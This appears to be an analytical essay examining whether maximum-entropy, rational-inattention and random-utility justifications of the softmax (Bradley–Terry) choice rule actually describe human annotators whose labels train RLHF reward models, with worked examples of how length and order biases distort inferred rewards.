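# Do the optimality arguments for softmax choice describe human annotators?

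## The softmax rule and the question it raises about annotators

Under the softmax rule, the probability that a person picks an option from a set is proportional to exp(β × utility), where utility is how good the person takes the option to be and β sets how strongly choices depend on utility. Psychologists and economists first used models of this family to study how people tell similar stimuli apart and how commuters choose between means of transport, respectively. Developers of AI systems now use the rule to learn from human judgments. They ask people which of two outputs is better, assume that the answers follow the softmax rule, and infer a numerical score for any output the system might produce.

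The softmax rule can be derived from the principle of maximum entropy, from the cost of acquiring information, or from the idea that people choose the best option after random noise is added to each option's utility. Papers on AI training often cite these derivations as reasons to use the rule. The derivations are mathematically sound, but it is much less clear what they imply about the people who do the labelling.

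### One prompt, two responses, one choice

An annotator is a person who compares or rates the outputs of an AI system. In the most common task, the annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the response they prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. If the annotator picks the apology, the dataset gains one entry that records the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how much better the winner was or why.

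Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each pair of prompt and response a single number, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Annotators often disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites an instruction-following project in which labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, even after screening. So a learner cannot assume that every annotator always picks the response that ranks higher on a single scale of quality. It needs a model in which annotators pick the better response only with some probability.

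### The rule and its two-option form

For a set of options with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, the softmax rule reads:

P(option i) = exp(β·uᵢ) / [exp(β·u₁) + exp(β·u₂) + …]

At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever its utility. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the best option. Other fields have their own names for the rule, among them Boltzmann rationality and the multinomial logit model.

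With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·(u_A − u_B))]

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the utility difference multiplied by β. Suppose A is better than B by one unit of utility. At β = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the annotator picks A with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. At β = 2, exp(−2) is about 0.14, and the probability rises to 88%. If the two responses are equally good, the probability is 50% at any β.

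The model is easier to reason about in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because the log-odds of choosing A are β times the utility gap. Log-odds therefore add along a chain of comparisons. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, a strong prediction that data can contradict.

The formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), each annotator has a private utility for each response, and a fresh random disturbance shifts it each time they choose. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives a different reading, which it calls the canonical one. In that reading, each response has one fixed utility, each annotator has a fixed bias and gives a deterministic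 verdict, and the probability arises because the developer draws the annotator at random.

Both readings can produce the same data. Suppose every annotator picks A from a pair with probability 84%, independently of the others. Two annotators will then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). The rate is the same if 84% of annotators always prefer A and the other 16% always prefer B. A dataset with one label per person therefore cannot show whether a minority label is a slip or a considered opinion. Asking the same people to label the pair again would help distinguish the two.

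### Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

Reward inference means estimating a reward function from choices like these. Utility belongs to the annotator, and reward is the learner's estimate of it. The standard method is maximum likelihood: among all the reward functions the network can represent, find the one under which the recorded choices were most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity to minimise as

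L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is a prompt, y⁺ the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Each term is small when the network already gives the winner a much higher reward and large when it has the two the wrong way round. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the data only if annotators really choose by the Bradley–Terry model. When they do, Halpern and colleagues call the model correctly specified.

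A single pair shows what the fit does. Let 100 annotators compare A and B, let 73 of them choose A, and call the reward gap d. The log-likelihood is 73·log σ(d) + 27·log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is 73 − 100·σ(d), which reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the best estimate is d = log(73/27), about 0.99. The fit has turned a win rate into a reward gap by running the logistic curve backwards. (Had all 100 chosen A, the likelihood would keep rising with d and there would be no finite estimate.)

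Real datasets almost never contain 100 votes on one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models. At the time of their comparison, the Arena had ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so there is no win rate for the pair and the network has to pool labels from similar responses. The assumed curve then converts these pooled frequencies into reward gaps, so an error in the curve produces errors in the rewards.

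### Choices identify only β times utility

The likelihood depends on the rewards only through β·(r(A) − r(B)), so adding the same constant to both rewards leaves it unchanged. As Zeng and colleagues note, the fit is therefore unique only once the reward of some reference response is known.

Choice data don't determine the scale of the rewards either. A win rate of 88% fits a gap of 2 at β = 1, a gap of 1 at β = 2 and a gap of 4 at β = 0.5. An annotator with mild preferences and little noise in their choices produces the same labels as one with strong preferences and more noise. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) makes the general point that choice data identify only the product of β and the reward scale, so any claim about the right β is meaningless until somebody fixes that scale.

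Most work avoids the problem by leaving β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. The learned reward is then β times utility, up to a constant. This is harmless if β is the same for all the labels, because it scales every gap by the same factor. But if β differs between annotators or between easy and hard comparisons, the learner treats consistency as strength of preference and inflates the gaps for pairs that people judge consistently.

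Separating β from utility requires information beyond the choices themselves. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) calibrated β by giving people a known reward function, asking for feedback according to it, and fitting β to their answers. This works in a gridworld, where the experimenter can announce that red squares are worth more than blue ones. Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that it is feasible for most tasks, and it is hard to see what utility function an experimenter could announce for advice about emailing a professor. Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high damaged the inferred reward more than setting it too low. This does not conflict with Pitis, because the learner in Ghosal's study weighed a fixed set of candidate rewards whose scale was already given.

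### What "softmax is justified" can mean

Kaufmann and colleagues list reasons why the softmax rule is popular. It has a closed form, so gradients are easy to compute. It satisfies a consistency condition on choice due to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, although they add that people are probably not rational enough for the condition to be safe to assume. An earlier result also shows that its use is "justified by the principle of maximum entropy". These reasons differ in kind, and saying that softmax is justified could mean any of three claims.

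**The normative claim** is that an ideal agent would choose by the softmax rule. An agent with no limits would take the best option every time, whereas a softmax agent at β = 1 takes the worse of two options 27% of the time when their utilities differ by 1. The claim therefore always comes with a constraint or an extra goal that makes such behaviour ideal. Pitis derives the rule from axioms about how an artificial agent should act, and describes the choice between softmax and plain maximisation as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. Pitis explicitly intends the axioms to prescribe, whereas Luce wanted to model human choice. Even as a prescription, the theorem does not cover the labelling task, because it needs at least three options. With two, the axiom on choice probabilities allows any increasing function of the utility gap, not just the logistic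 curve.

**The descriptive claim** is that some assignment of utilities and some β reproduce the frequencies of annotators' choices. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) treats this as "essentially an empirical question" and adopts the rule as a reasonable hypothesis. That seems right, since the hypothesis can fail a test. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked the chain property on 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of one model, log-odds were on average 1.37 times as large as the fitted scores predicted. The Arena gives a model one score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores a single answer to a single prompt, so Bakshi and colleagues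 extend the result to reward models only as a hypothesis. Still, the result shows what evidence for or against the descriptive claim looks like.

**The practical claim** is that the rule is useful for fitting data even if annotators do not follow it. Sun and colleagues make the most developed case, arguing that a developer who wants to pick the best of several responses needs the reward only to rank them correctly, so the exact choice probabilities can be wrong. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the rule misses some nuances of human decisions but captures the fact that people err more often when two options are close.

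That last defence fits any increasing link function (the curve that turns a utility gap into a probability), not only the logistic. It also fits the normal (probit) curve, which gives different rewards. A 99% win rate implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% win rate does under the logistic curve, and 3.8 times as large under the normal curve. This difference doesn't affect which response is picked as best, but it can affect training, because RLHF usually trades reward against staying close to the original model. Halpern and colleagues point out that under strong optimisation even a small reward gap can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another.

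The practical claim also depends on facts about people. The argument from order requires that annotators pick the better response more often than not, and more reliably as the gap between the responses widens. If a whole group of annotators prefers the longer of two responses regardless of content, the fitted order will be wrong whichever curve the developer chooses. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) similarly uses assumptions about the preferences people actually hold to explain why RLHF succeeds in practice even though it can violate basic majority principles from voting theory.

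Authors do not always distinguish these claims. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says RLHF rests on the premise that people have a latent reward function behind their preferences, "or that this is a reasonable modeling assumption". The first claim is about people and the second is about modelling, so evidence for one need not support the other.

### What reward inference needs

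The derivations mostly address the normative claim, or a related question about what a modeller should assume when little is known. The random-utility derivation comes closest to describing a person, but it too depends on an assumption, that the disturbances have a certain distribution. Reward inference requires the descriptive claim, or at least the practical one. It uses the choice model to infer utilities from labels, so its accuracy depends on how well the assumed process matches the one that produced the labels. If 88% of annotators pick a response because it appeared first on the screen, the fitted model will assign that response a reward advantage of 2. A proof that an ideal agent would choose by softmax does not correct this error.

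How well the match holds for real annotators depends largely on the three assumptions below. Sun and colleagues include the first two in their formal statement of the model. Zeng and colleagues list the third as one limitation of softmax models fitted to free choices from a larger set of options.

- *Stable utilities:* each response has one utility, the same from one annotator to the next and from one day to the next.
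- *Independent errors:* a mistake on one label tells nothing about mistakes on others, so that errors average out as labels accumulate.
- *A fixed choice set:* the annotator chooses among exactly the options that the learner takes to have been on offer.

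## Maximum entropy: a rule for the modeller's ignorance

The principle of maximum entropy is a method for assigning probabilities when one knows only a few averages. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the influential case for it in 1957. Many distributions usually fit what the modeller knows, and the principle picks the one with the highest Shannon entropy:

H = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. For a choice between two options, it is zero when one is certain and peaks at ln 2, about 0.69, when both are equally likely. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) write in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that, roughly speaking, maximising entropy minimises the assumptions in the model.

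### From a known average to the softmax rule

Suppose a modeller knows the utilities u₁, u₂ and so on of the options, knows that the annotator's choices yield an average utility of U, and knows nothing else. The modeller then maximises H subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and Σ pᵢuᵢ = U. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint and finds the point at which the combined expression (the Lagrangian) stops changing. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, writes it out for physical energies. With utilities, and the sign of the last term reversed, it reads

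L = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + β(Σ pᵢuᵢ − U)

The derivative with respect to pᵢ is −ln pᵢ − 1 − α + βuᵢ. Setting it to zero gives pᵢ = exp(βuᵢ) · exp(−1 − α). The second factor is the same for every option, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so it equals 1/Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ), which gives the softmax rule. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution that meets the constraints has entropy as high.

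In this derivation β is the multiplier on the utility constraint, and U determines its value. β is 0 when U equals the plain average of the utilities, and it grows without limit as U approaches the utility of the best option.

If an annotator chooses between two options, A worth 1 and B worth 0, and the average utility is 0.73, they must be choosing A 73% of the time, so β is about 0.99. Only one probability gives that average, so maximising entropy doesn't affect the result. The logistic curve appears only when one constraint covers several comparisons.

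Suppose two pairs have utility gaps of 1 and 2, and the modeller knows only that, over both pairs together, the annotator gains 2.49 units on average compared with always taking the worse response. A softmax annotator with β = 1, who chooses the better response 73% of the time in the first pair and 88% in the second, matches that average. So does an annotator who is right 83% of the time in both pairs. Total entropy is 0.95 for the softmax annotator and 0.91 for the other, so the principle selects softmax, and would do so even if the real annotator were equally accurate on both pairs. Maximising entropy introduces the pattern of more errors on close calls, which the known average doesn't imply.

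### Whose uncertainty this is

The selected distribution describes the modeller's information. If a second modeller also knew how often the annotator was right on each pair, the same principle would give that modeller different probabilities, although the annotator had not changed. No step of the derivation describes an annotator reading, comparing or making a slip. (A separate derivation treats entropy as a cost that the chooser pays, and that one does describe a process.)

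The formula can be mistaken for a law of behaviour because the same mathematics predicts how molecules spread over energy levels. Korbel separates two arguments that happen to give the same answer. One is the inference just described, and the other is based on counting configurations. For example, five dice that sum to 19 might show 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which can occur in 120 orders, or four 4s and a 3, which can occur in only 5. If every order is equally likely, the first result is 24 times as probable. In large systems, nearly all the probability is concentrated near the distribution with the highest entropy.

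The counting argument does assume something about the world, namely that all the configurations that fit the average are equally likely. For annotators, the equivalent assumption is that every sequence of labels with the same total utility is equally likely. This is false if annotators are right 83% of the time however large the gap in utility.

### The argument in reward learning

The statement by Kaufmann and colleagues that maximum entropy justifies softmax goes back to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off as choices that follow the softmax rule. Its appendix argues for the rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning they accept an option above some threshold instead of searching for the best. Jeon and colleagues represent this by fixing the person's expected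 reward at the best available reward minus an error ε. Maximising entropy under that constraint gives softmax, with a β that falls as ε rises. They conclude that the rule models a satisficing person "without implicitly adding in any other assumptions about the human's choice".

The theorem is correct, but fixing the average is not the same as satisficing. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a person takes either of the first two with equal probability and never the third. Their average is 9.5. The softmax distribution with the same average assigns the options probabilities of 59%, 40% and 1%. A softmax chooser would therefore sometimes take the worthless option, which Simon's satisficer would never do, and would favour the best option over the second best, while this satisficer is indifferent between them.

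Applying the constraint to each pair separately also causes a problem. In a pair with gap d, an expected error of ε means that the person picks the worse response with probability ε/d. If ε were 0.27 for every pair, the error rate would be 27% at a gap of 1 but 54% at a gap of 0.5, so annotators would get the closer pair wrong more often than not. To obtain the Bradley–Terry model with a single β, the modeller has to know an average over all the pairs, as in the example above.

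In reward inference, the modeller knows neither that average nor the utilities that go into it. The derivation can still give a likelihood for each candidate reward function, conditional on some β, but it doesn't justify assuming that β is the same for every annotator and every prompt.

Other versions take their constraints from data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Brian Ziebart's work of 2008 and 2010 with deriving softmax as the maximum-entropy distribution that matches constraints implied by observed behaviour. Hamilton and colleagues present an older result for paired comparisons, which requires each item's expected number of wins to equal its observed number. Maximising entropy then gives the Bradley–Terry model, and each item's score is the multiplier on its win-count constraint, with the sign reversed. This derivation does not use utility. The scores are the numbers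 that make the predicted win totals match the observed ones, and reading them as how good an annotator thinks each response is requires a further argument. Hamilton and colleagues also report that Luce, whose choice axiom leads to the same formula, doubted that maximum entropy applied to choice.

Matching the win totals is weak evidence for the Bradley–Terry model in any case. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) prove in *To stay discovered* that when every item meets every other once, the model can reproduce essentially any possible set of average win totals. A test therefore has to look at individual pairs, as the Arena study did. Aldous and Kolesnik also show that replacing entropy with a certain other function, under the same constraints, gives a Cauchy curve, which approaches certainty far more slowly than the logistic. Under the Cauchy curve, a 99% win rate implies a gap 36 times as large as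 a 73% win rate does, compared with 4.6 times under the logistic.

### What the Shore–Johnson axioms add

If the choice of function matters this much, a defender needs a reason to maximise entropy in particular. John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered one in 1980. Instead of appealing to ignorance, they asked what any consistent method of inferring probabilities from averages must satisfy. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state the conditions in plain terms:

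- The method gives a single answer.
- Relabelling the options does not change the answer.
- It makes no difference whether one treats separate subsets of the options on their own or as part of the whole.
- It makes no difference whether one treats independent systems, with independent constraints, separately or jointly.
- With no information at all, every option is equally likely.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon entropy satisfies their conditions, and Pitis counts their theorem among the independent derivations of softmax. But Jizba and Korbel, building on a theorem by Jos Uffink, argue that the conditions allow a family of entropies indexed by a number q, with Shannon's at q = 1. Singling out Shannon's requires the stronger condition that the inferred joint distribution treats the two systems as statistically independent whenever the constraints do not connect them. *Maximum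 Entropy* (2009) argues that a suitably worded axiom about systems known to be independent is enough to fix the usual entropy for all cases. Korbel answers that having no information about a connection differs from knowing that there is none.

The dispute has practical consequences for reward inference. Take three responses with utilities 0, 1 and 2 and an average utility of 1.5. Maximising Shannon entropy gives choice probabilities of 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%. With q = 2, the probabilities rise linearly with utility, to 8.3%, 33.3% and 58.3%. A learner that assumed softmax and saw the second set would infer a utility gap of 1.39 between the bottom two responses and 0.56 between the top two, although the true gaps are equal. It is also not obvious which distribution commits the modeller to less, because the second gives a lower probability to the best response but also to the worst. *Order-theoretic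 models for decision-making* (2024) makes the general point that, under a linear constraint, some distributions other than softmax are also maximally uncertain in its ordering, and that maximising entropy does not select them.

The stronger independence condition also matters for labels, because it leads a modeller who has separate facts about two comparisons to treat the errors on them as independent. That is one of the assumptions about annotators that needs checking. Even if Shore and Johnson were right about uniqueness, their axioms apply to the person drawing the inference, so an annotator could choose in any way without violating them.

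### A second constraint gives a second model

The argument supports the descriptive claim only if nothing but average utility systematically affects annotators' choices. Suppose the modeller also knows how often annotators choose the response shown first and how long the chosen responses are on average. Using only the utility constraint would then violate the maximum entropy principle by ignoring available information.

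Let fᵢ be 1 if response i appears first and 0 otherwise, and let ℓᵢ be its length. The modeller adds two constraints, Σ pᵢfᵢ = F and Σ pᵢℓᵢ = M, where F and M are the known averages, with multipliers γ and λ. Setting the derivative to zero now gives −ln pᵢ − 1 − α + βuᵢ + γfᵢ + λℓᵢ = 0, and therefore

P(option i) ∝ exp(βuᵢ + γfᵢ + λℓᵢ)

As before, the constraints apply to averages over many comparisons, so that one set of multipliers covers them all. For a pair, the log-odds of choosing A are

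β(u_A − u_B) + γ(f_A − f_B) + λ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

If the original model already predicts the right averages, γ and λ are zero and the model stays the same. Otherwise, the original model is no longer the maximum-entropy model.

The two additions cause different problems. Suppose annotators choose the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, so γ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Let A be better by 1 unit, with β = 1. A then wins 80% of the time when shown first and 64% when shown second. If the developer randomises the order, A wins 72% of the time overall, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.96, close to the true value of 1. If A always comes first, the fit gives a gap of 1.41.

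Randomising the order of the responses does not remove a preference for length, because length is a property of the response itself. Suppose B's extra length adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while A's higher utility adds 0.3 to its own. Annotators then choose A only 47% of the time, and the learned reward ranks B higher. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, because a reward equal to βu + λℓ reproduces every choice probability. So a good fit does not show that the reward measures utility. Maximum entropy does not determine whether the preference for length is an error or part of what annotators value, so the modeller has to decide that before writing the constraint.

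### Whether softmax is still the safe default

A defender of maximum entropy can accept all of this, because the principle was always conditional on what the modeller knows. A modeller who knows of no bias has no grounds for adding one, such as an arbitrary length term. Softmax at least ties choices to utility without favouring any other factor.

This reply is right for a modeller with no other information. But researchers have since measured biases towards longer and earlier answers, so developers now have such information. They may not know how large the effects are among their own annotators, but they can estimate them by swapping the order of some pairs or by comparing responses of similar quality and different length. If they leave out the terms for these biases, they need a reason other than ignorance, such as evidence that the effects are small in their data.

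It is also doubtful that softmax is "safe". Softmax is the least committal model of choices given utilities, but reward inference works from choices to utilities. Used this way, the one-constraint model makes a strong assumption, because it treats any stable tendency in the labels as a difference in reward. If 10,000 annotators compare two equally good responses and 60% pick the longer one, the fitted reward gap is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.02, though the true gap is zero. Collecting more labels would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

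## Costly information: when errors are an optimal economy of attention

Unlike maximum entropy, the theory of rational inattention describes how a person gets from seeing the options to choosing one. It assumes that people must make an effort to learn how good their options are, and that they stop when a better choice is no longer worth more effort. Some errors are then worth making, because avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth. The economist Christopher Sims introduced the framework in papers of 1998 and 2003. In 2015 Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied it to choices among a few options and derived a generalised softmax rule.

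### Buying information before choosing

The annotator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the responses might be. They can then ask any question, such as whether the code runs or whether a date is right. Matějka and McKay measure what the annotator learns by the expected fall in the entropy of their beliefs, which is the mutual information between the findings and the responses' true utilities. They subtract λ from the annotator's expected utility for each unit of information. The measure suits someone who asks yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, because the expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in entropy.

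An optimal chooser never pays to distinguish two findings that lead to the same choice. Each finding can therefore stand for the option it leads to, and the problem reduces to setting Pᵢ(u), the probability of choosing option i when the true utilities are u. Let wᵢ be the average of Pᵢ(u) over the prior, that is, the probability of choosing option i before the annotator has learned anything. With E for averages over the prior, the annotator maximises

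E[Σ uᵢPᵢ(u)] − λ · (E[Σ Pᵢ(u) ln Pᵢ(u)] − Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

The first term is expected utility and the bracket is the mutual information. The probabilities must sum to 1 for every u, which adds a multiplier μ(u). Setting the derivative with respect to Pᵢ(u) to zero gives

uᵢ − λ ln Pᵢ(u) + λ ln wᵢ − μ(u) = 0

and therefore

Pᵢ(u) = wᵢ exp(uᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(uⱼ/λ)

This is the softmax rule with β = 1/λ and a weight on each option. Each weight must equal the average probability of choosing that option, which itself depends on the weights, so they are not free parameters. For two options, A and B, the log-odds of choosing A are (u_A − u_B)/λ + ln(w_A/w_B).

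Suppose an annotator compares two responses, one of which is better by 1 unit of utility. Each is equally likely to be the better one, and information costs λ = 1 per unit. Finding out for certain takes ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information, so it costs 0.69 but raises expected utility by only 0.5 over a guess. The annotator does best by being right 73% of the time, which gains 0.23 over a guess and costs 0.11. That 73% is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of 1 at β = 1, and the annotator chooses it because further accuracy would cost more than it adds.

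### When the weights are equal

The choice rule reduces to plain softmax when swapping the options would leave the annotator's prior beliefs unchanged. Each of the N options then has weight 1/N, whatever else the prior contains. Matějka and McKay call this case a plausible benchmark for a chooser who cannot tell the options apart before studying them.

Annotators can usually tell two responses apart at a glance, because one is longer or has headings. If λ and the gap are both still 1, and the annotator expects the longer response to be better 60% of the time, the weights are 0.72 for the longer response and 0.28 for the shorter. The annotator then chooses correctly 87% of the time when the longer response is better, but only 52% of the time when the shorter one is. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives a gap of 1.93 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, although both true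 gaps are 1.

This annotator uses length as a clue to quality that takes little effort to check, not because they like longer responses. Within the theory, they are right to do so as long as the clue is accurate. If the longer response is better only 40% of the time in the current batch, an annotator with the same beliefs will still choose it in 64% of comparisons. The derivation shows that choices are optimal given the prior, even if the prior is false.

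### Stakes, and options that nobody examines

Doubling all the utilities has the same effect as halving λ, so the theory predicts fewer errors when more is at stake. In the example, doubling the gap to 2 cuts the error rate from 48% to 19% when the shorter response is better, and from 13% to 7% when the longer one is. The prior also has less influence, because it is now worth reading more before deciding.

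Lower stakes or stronger expectations work in the other direction, and past a certain point the annotator stops reading. With a gap of 1 and λ = 1, that happens once they expect the longer response to be better at least 73% of the time. They then always choose the longer response, and the shorter one has a weight of zero, so it would not be chosen however good it was.

A chooser with three options can study two and ignore the third. Matějka and McKay describe a traveller who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. Each bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal chances, and the train is worth 0.5 for certain. Let λ be 0.4 and the correlation between the buses' speeds be −0.4. The train is the best choice when both buses are slow, which happens 15% of the time, but the formula still gives it a weight of zero. The traveller does better by working out which bus is faster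 than by checking whether both are slow. If an annotator did the same with three responses, reward inference would give the ignored response the lowest reward the fitting procedure allowed, even though the annotator had never judged it bad.

The result depends on what the chooser has to find out. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, separates the cost of learning which option has which features from the cost of learning which features suit the circumstances. When learning the features is costly, the optimal chooser never rules out any feature that is present, and sometimes picks even an option that is worse in every circumstance. The chooser also gives more weight to features that are common among the options. This case may be closer to annotation, where the main work is finding out what each response contains.

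### Habits as weights

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun derived almost the same formula in 2013 using ideas from thermodynamics. Their chooser starts with habitual choice probabilities Pᵢ and moves to new ones Qᵢ that maximise the "free energy"

Σ Qᵢuᵢ − (1/β) Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Pᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. The solution is Qᵢ ∝ Pᵢ exp(βuᵢ). If all the habits are equal, the divergence is negative entropy plus a constant, and the problem is mathematically the same as maximum entropy, except that the penalty now falls on the chooser. The main difference from rational inattention is that the weights here are habits the chooser already has, whether or not they suit the task, whereas Matějka and McKay's chooser sets them optimally.

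If an annotator would choose the first response 60% of the time without thinking, that habit adds 0.41 to the log-odds of choosing it, the same amount that an order term added in the maximum-entropy model. When the annotator has few resources (a low β), the habit affects the choice more than the difference in value between the responses does.

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested this account on 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each puzzle was a logical formula disguised as a ring of black and white dots, and exactly one of eight colour patterns solved it. Participants practised on four puzzles for 90 trials of 10 seconds each. They then did 285 test trials of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long each would last. One puzzle came up in 9 of every 19 test trials, which made its solution a natural default.

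For each person, Ortega and Stocker estimated one β per duration and one set of utilities per puzzle, and used the person's overall choice frequencies as their habits. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed ones by 0.035 bits on average, compared with 0.050 bits for plain softmax. β rose roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, and under time pressure people's choices moved back towards their habitual answers.

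The weighted rule fits better, but both errors were measured on the data used for estimation, and the habits add seven numbers per person. The comparison also doesn't show that people economise on attention optimally, because the experimenters set the time limits and the participants could not plan around them.

The test phase included a fifth puzzle that nobody had practised, the colour-inverse of the most common one. Its fitted utilities were nearly flat and varied from person to person, although solving it counted as a success like any other. This matters for reward inference because the fitted "utility" reflected what people had learned to solve, not only what they wanted to achieve.

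### Using deadlines to separate bias from utility

If weights and utilities both affect the log-odds, a learner needs some way to tell them apart. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, analyse a softmax rule that changes with the time t available:

P(option i at time t) ∝ exp(uᵢ/λ(t) + αᵢ)

Here αᵢ is an initial bias and λ(t) falls as time increases. With no time, the choice depends only on the bias, and with unlimited time the chooser always takes a best option. An earlier version, *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this with QR codes that pay one euro per black square. Each code has 441 squares, so a person with a few seconds can sample only some of them and may well choose a code with fewer black squares.

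Their contribution is theoretical. They prove which patterns of choice across deadlines the rule requires. For instance, if people favour A over B more strongly than C over D at one deadline, they must do so at every later one. They also show that a plausible neural process approximately produces the rule, and they support this with simulations. The process compares options two at a time and keeps the current winner until the deadline. They cite earlier studies of food choice as evidence that people choose worse under time pressure. Shoppers in a hurry rely on price and brand, which are visible at once, and look at origin and nutrition only when they have time. Annotators in a hurry may likewise rely on length and formatting, and check factual accuracy only when they have time.

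The rule suggests a test. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two responses 60% of the time under a short deadline and 45% under a long one. The log-odds of choosing the longer response fall from 0.41 to −0.20. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, so the fall indicates that the shorter response is better. The short-deadline labels alone would rank the longer one higher.

The bias cancels only if it stays the same at every deadline. Under rational inattention it changes, because the optimal weights depend on λ. In the earlier example with a 60% prior, halving λ would move the log-odds by 1 towards the better response if the bias were fixed. Instead, they move by 0.61 when the longer response is better and by 1.39 when the shorter one is. The comparison still identifies the better response in both cases, but misstates how much better it is.

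Kristensen and Zhu (2026) present more general methods in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*. They prove that an analyst who observes enough variation in the factors that affect payoffs and information costs can recover those factors' systematic effects without knowing the choosers' prior, even if that prior is wrong. Recovering the prior is harder. If people differ in ways the analyst doesn't observe, the analyst has to assume that their beliefs are not too far from the truth.

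### Other costs give other curves

Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the cost function, as a simple case shows. Suppose an annotator compares two items with a utility gap d and an even prior, and C(p) is the cost of being right with probability p. The annotator maximises p·d − C(p), so C′(p) = d at the optimum. With Shannon's entropy and λ = 1, C′(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and inverting it gives the logistic curve. If C′(p) were instead the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, the result would be the probit link.

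Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, generalise this to any number of options. They start from a random utility model and let W(u) be the expected value of the highest utility after random shocks are added. The model's choice probabilities are the q that maximises Σ qᵢuᵢ − W*(q), where W* is the convex conjugate of W. For softmax, where the shocks are Gumbel, −W* is Shannon's entropy. Other shock distributions give other functions, which they call generalised entropies. If one of these replaces Shannon's entropy in the information cost, a rationally inattentive chooser's choice probabilities match those of the corresponding random utility model, with each utility shifted according to the prior.

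So the probit and nested logit models have optimality derivations just as good as the one for softmax. Preferring softmax on these grounds requires evidence that attention costs follow Shannon's formula. Fosgerau and colleagues point out that this formula, unlike other cost functions, allows no information spillovers between options. Annotators probably save effort through such spillovers, because they can check a factual claim once when two responses share it.

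The later version of the paper, *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020), states the equivalence for one given prior. The equivalence therefore concerns a single set of choice probabilities, and experiments that change the situation can still distinguish the theories.

### What people do when accuracy pays

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out how to test the theory without first choosing a cost function. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, used such tests in four laboratory experiments with students at New York University and Columbia. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the payoff from each action depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, but very few people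 did.

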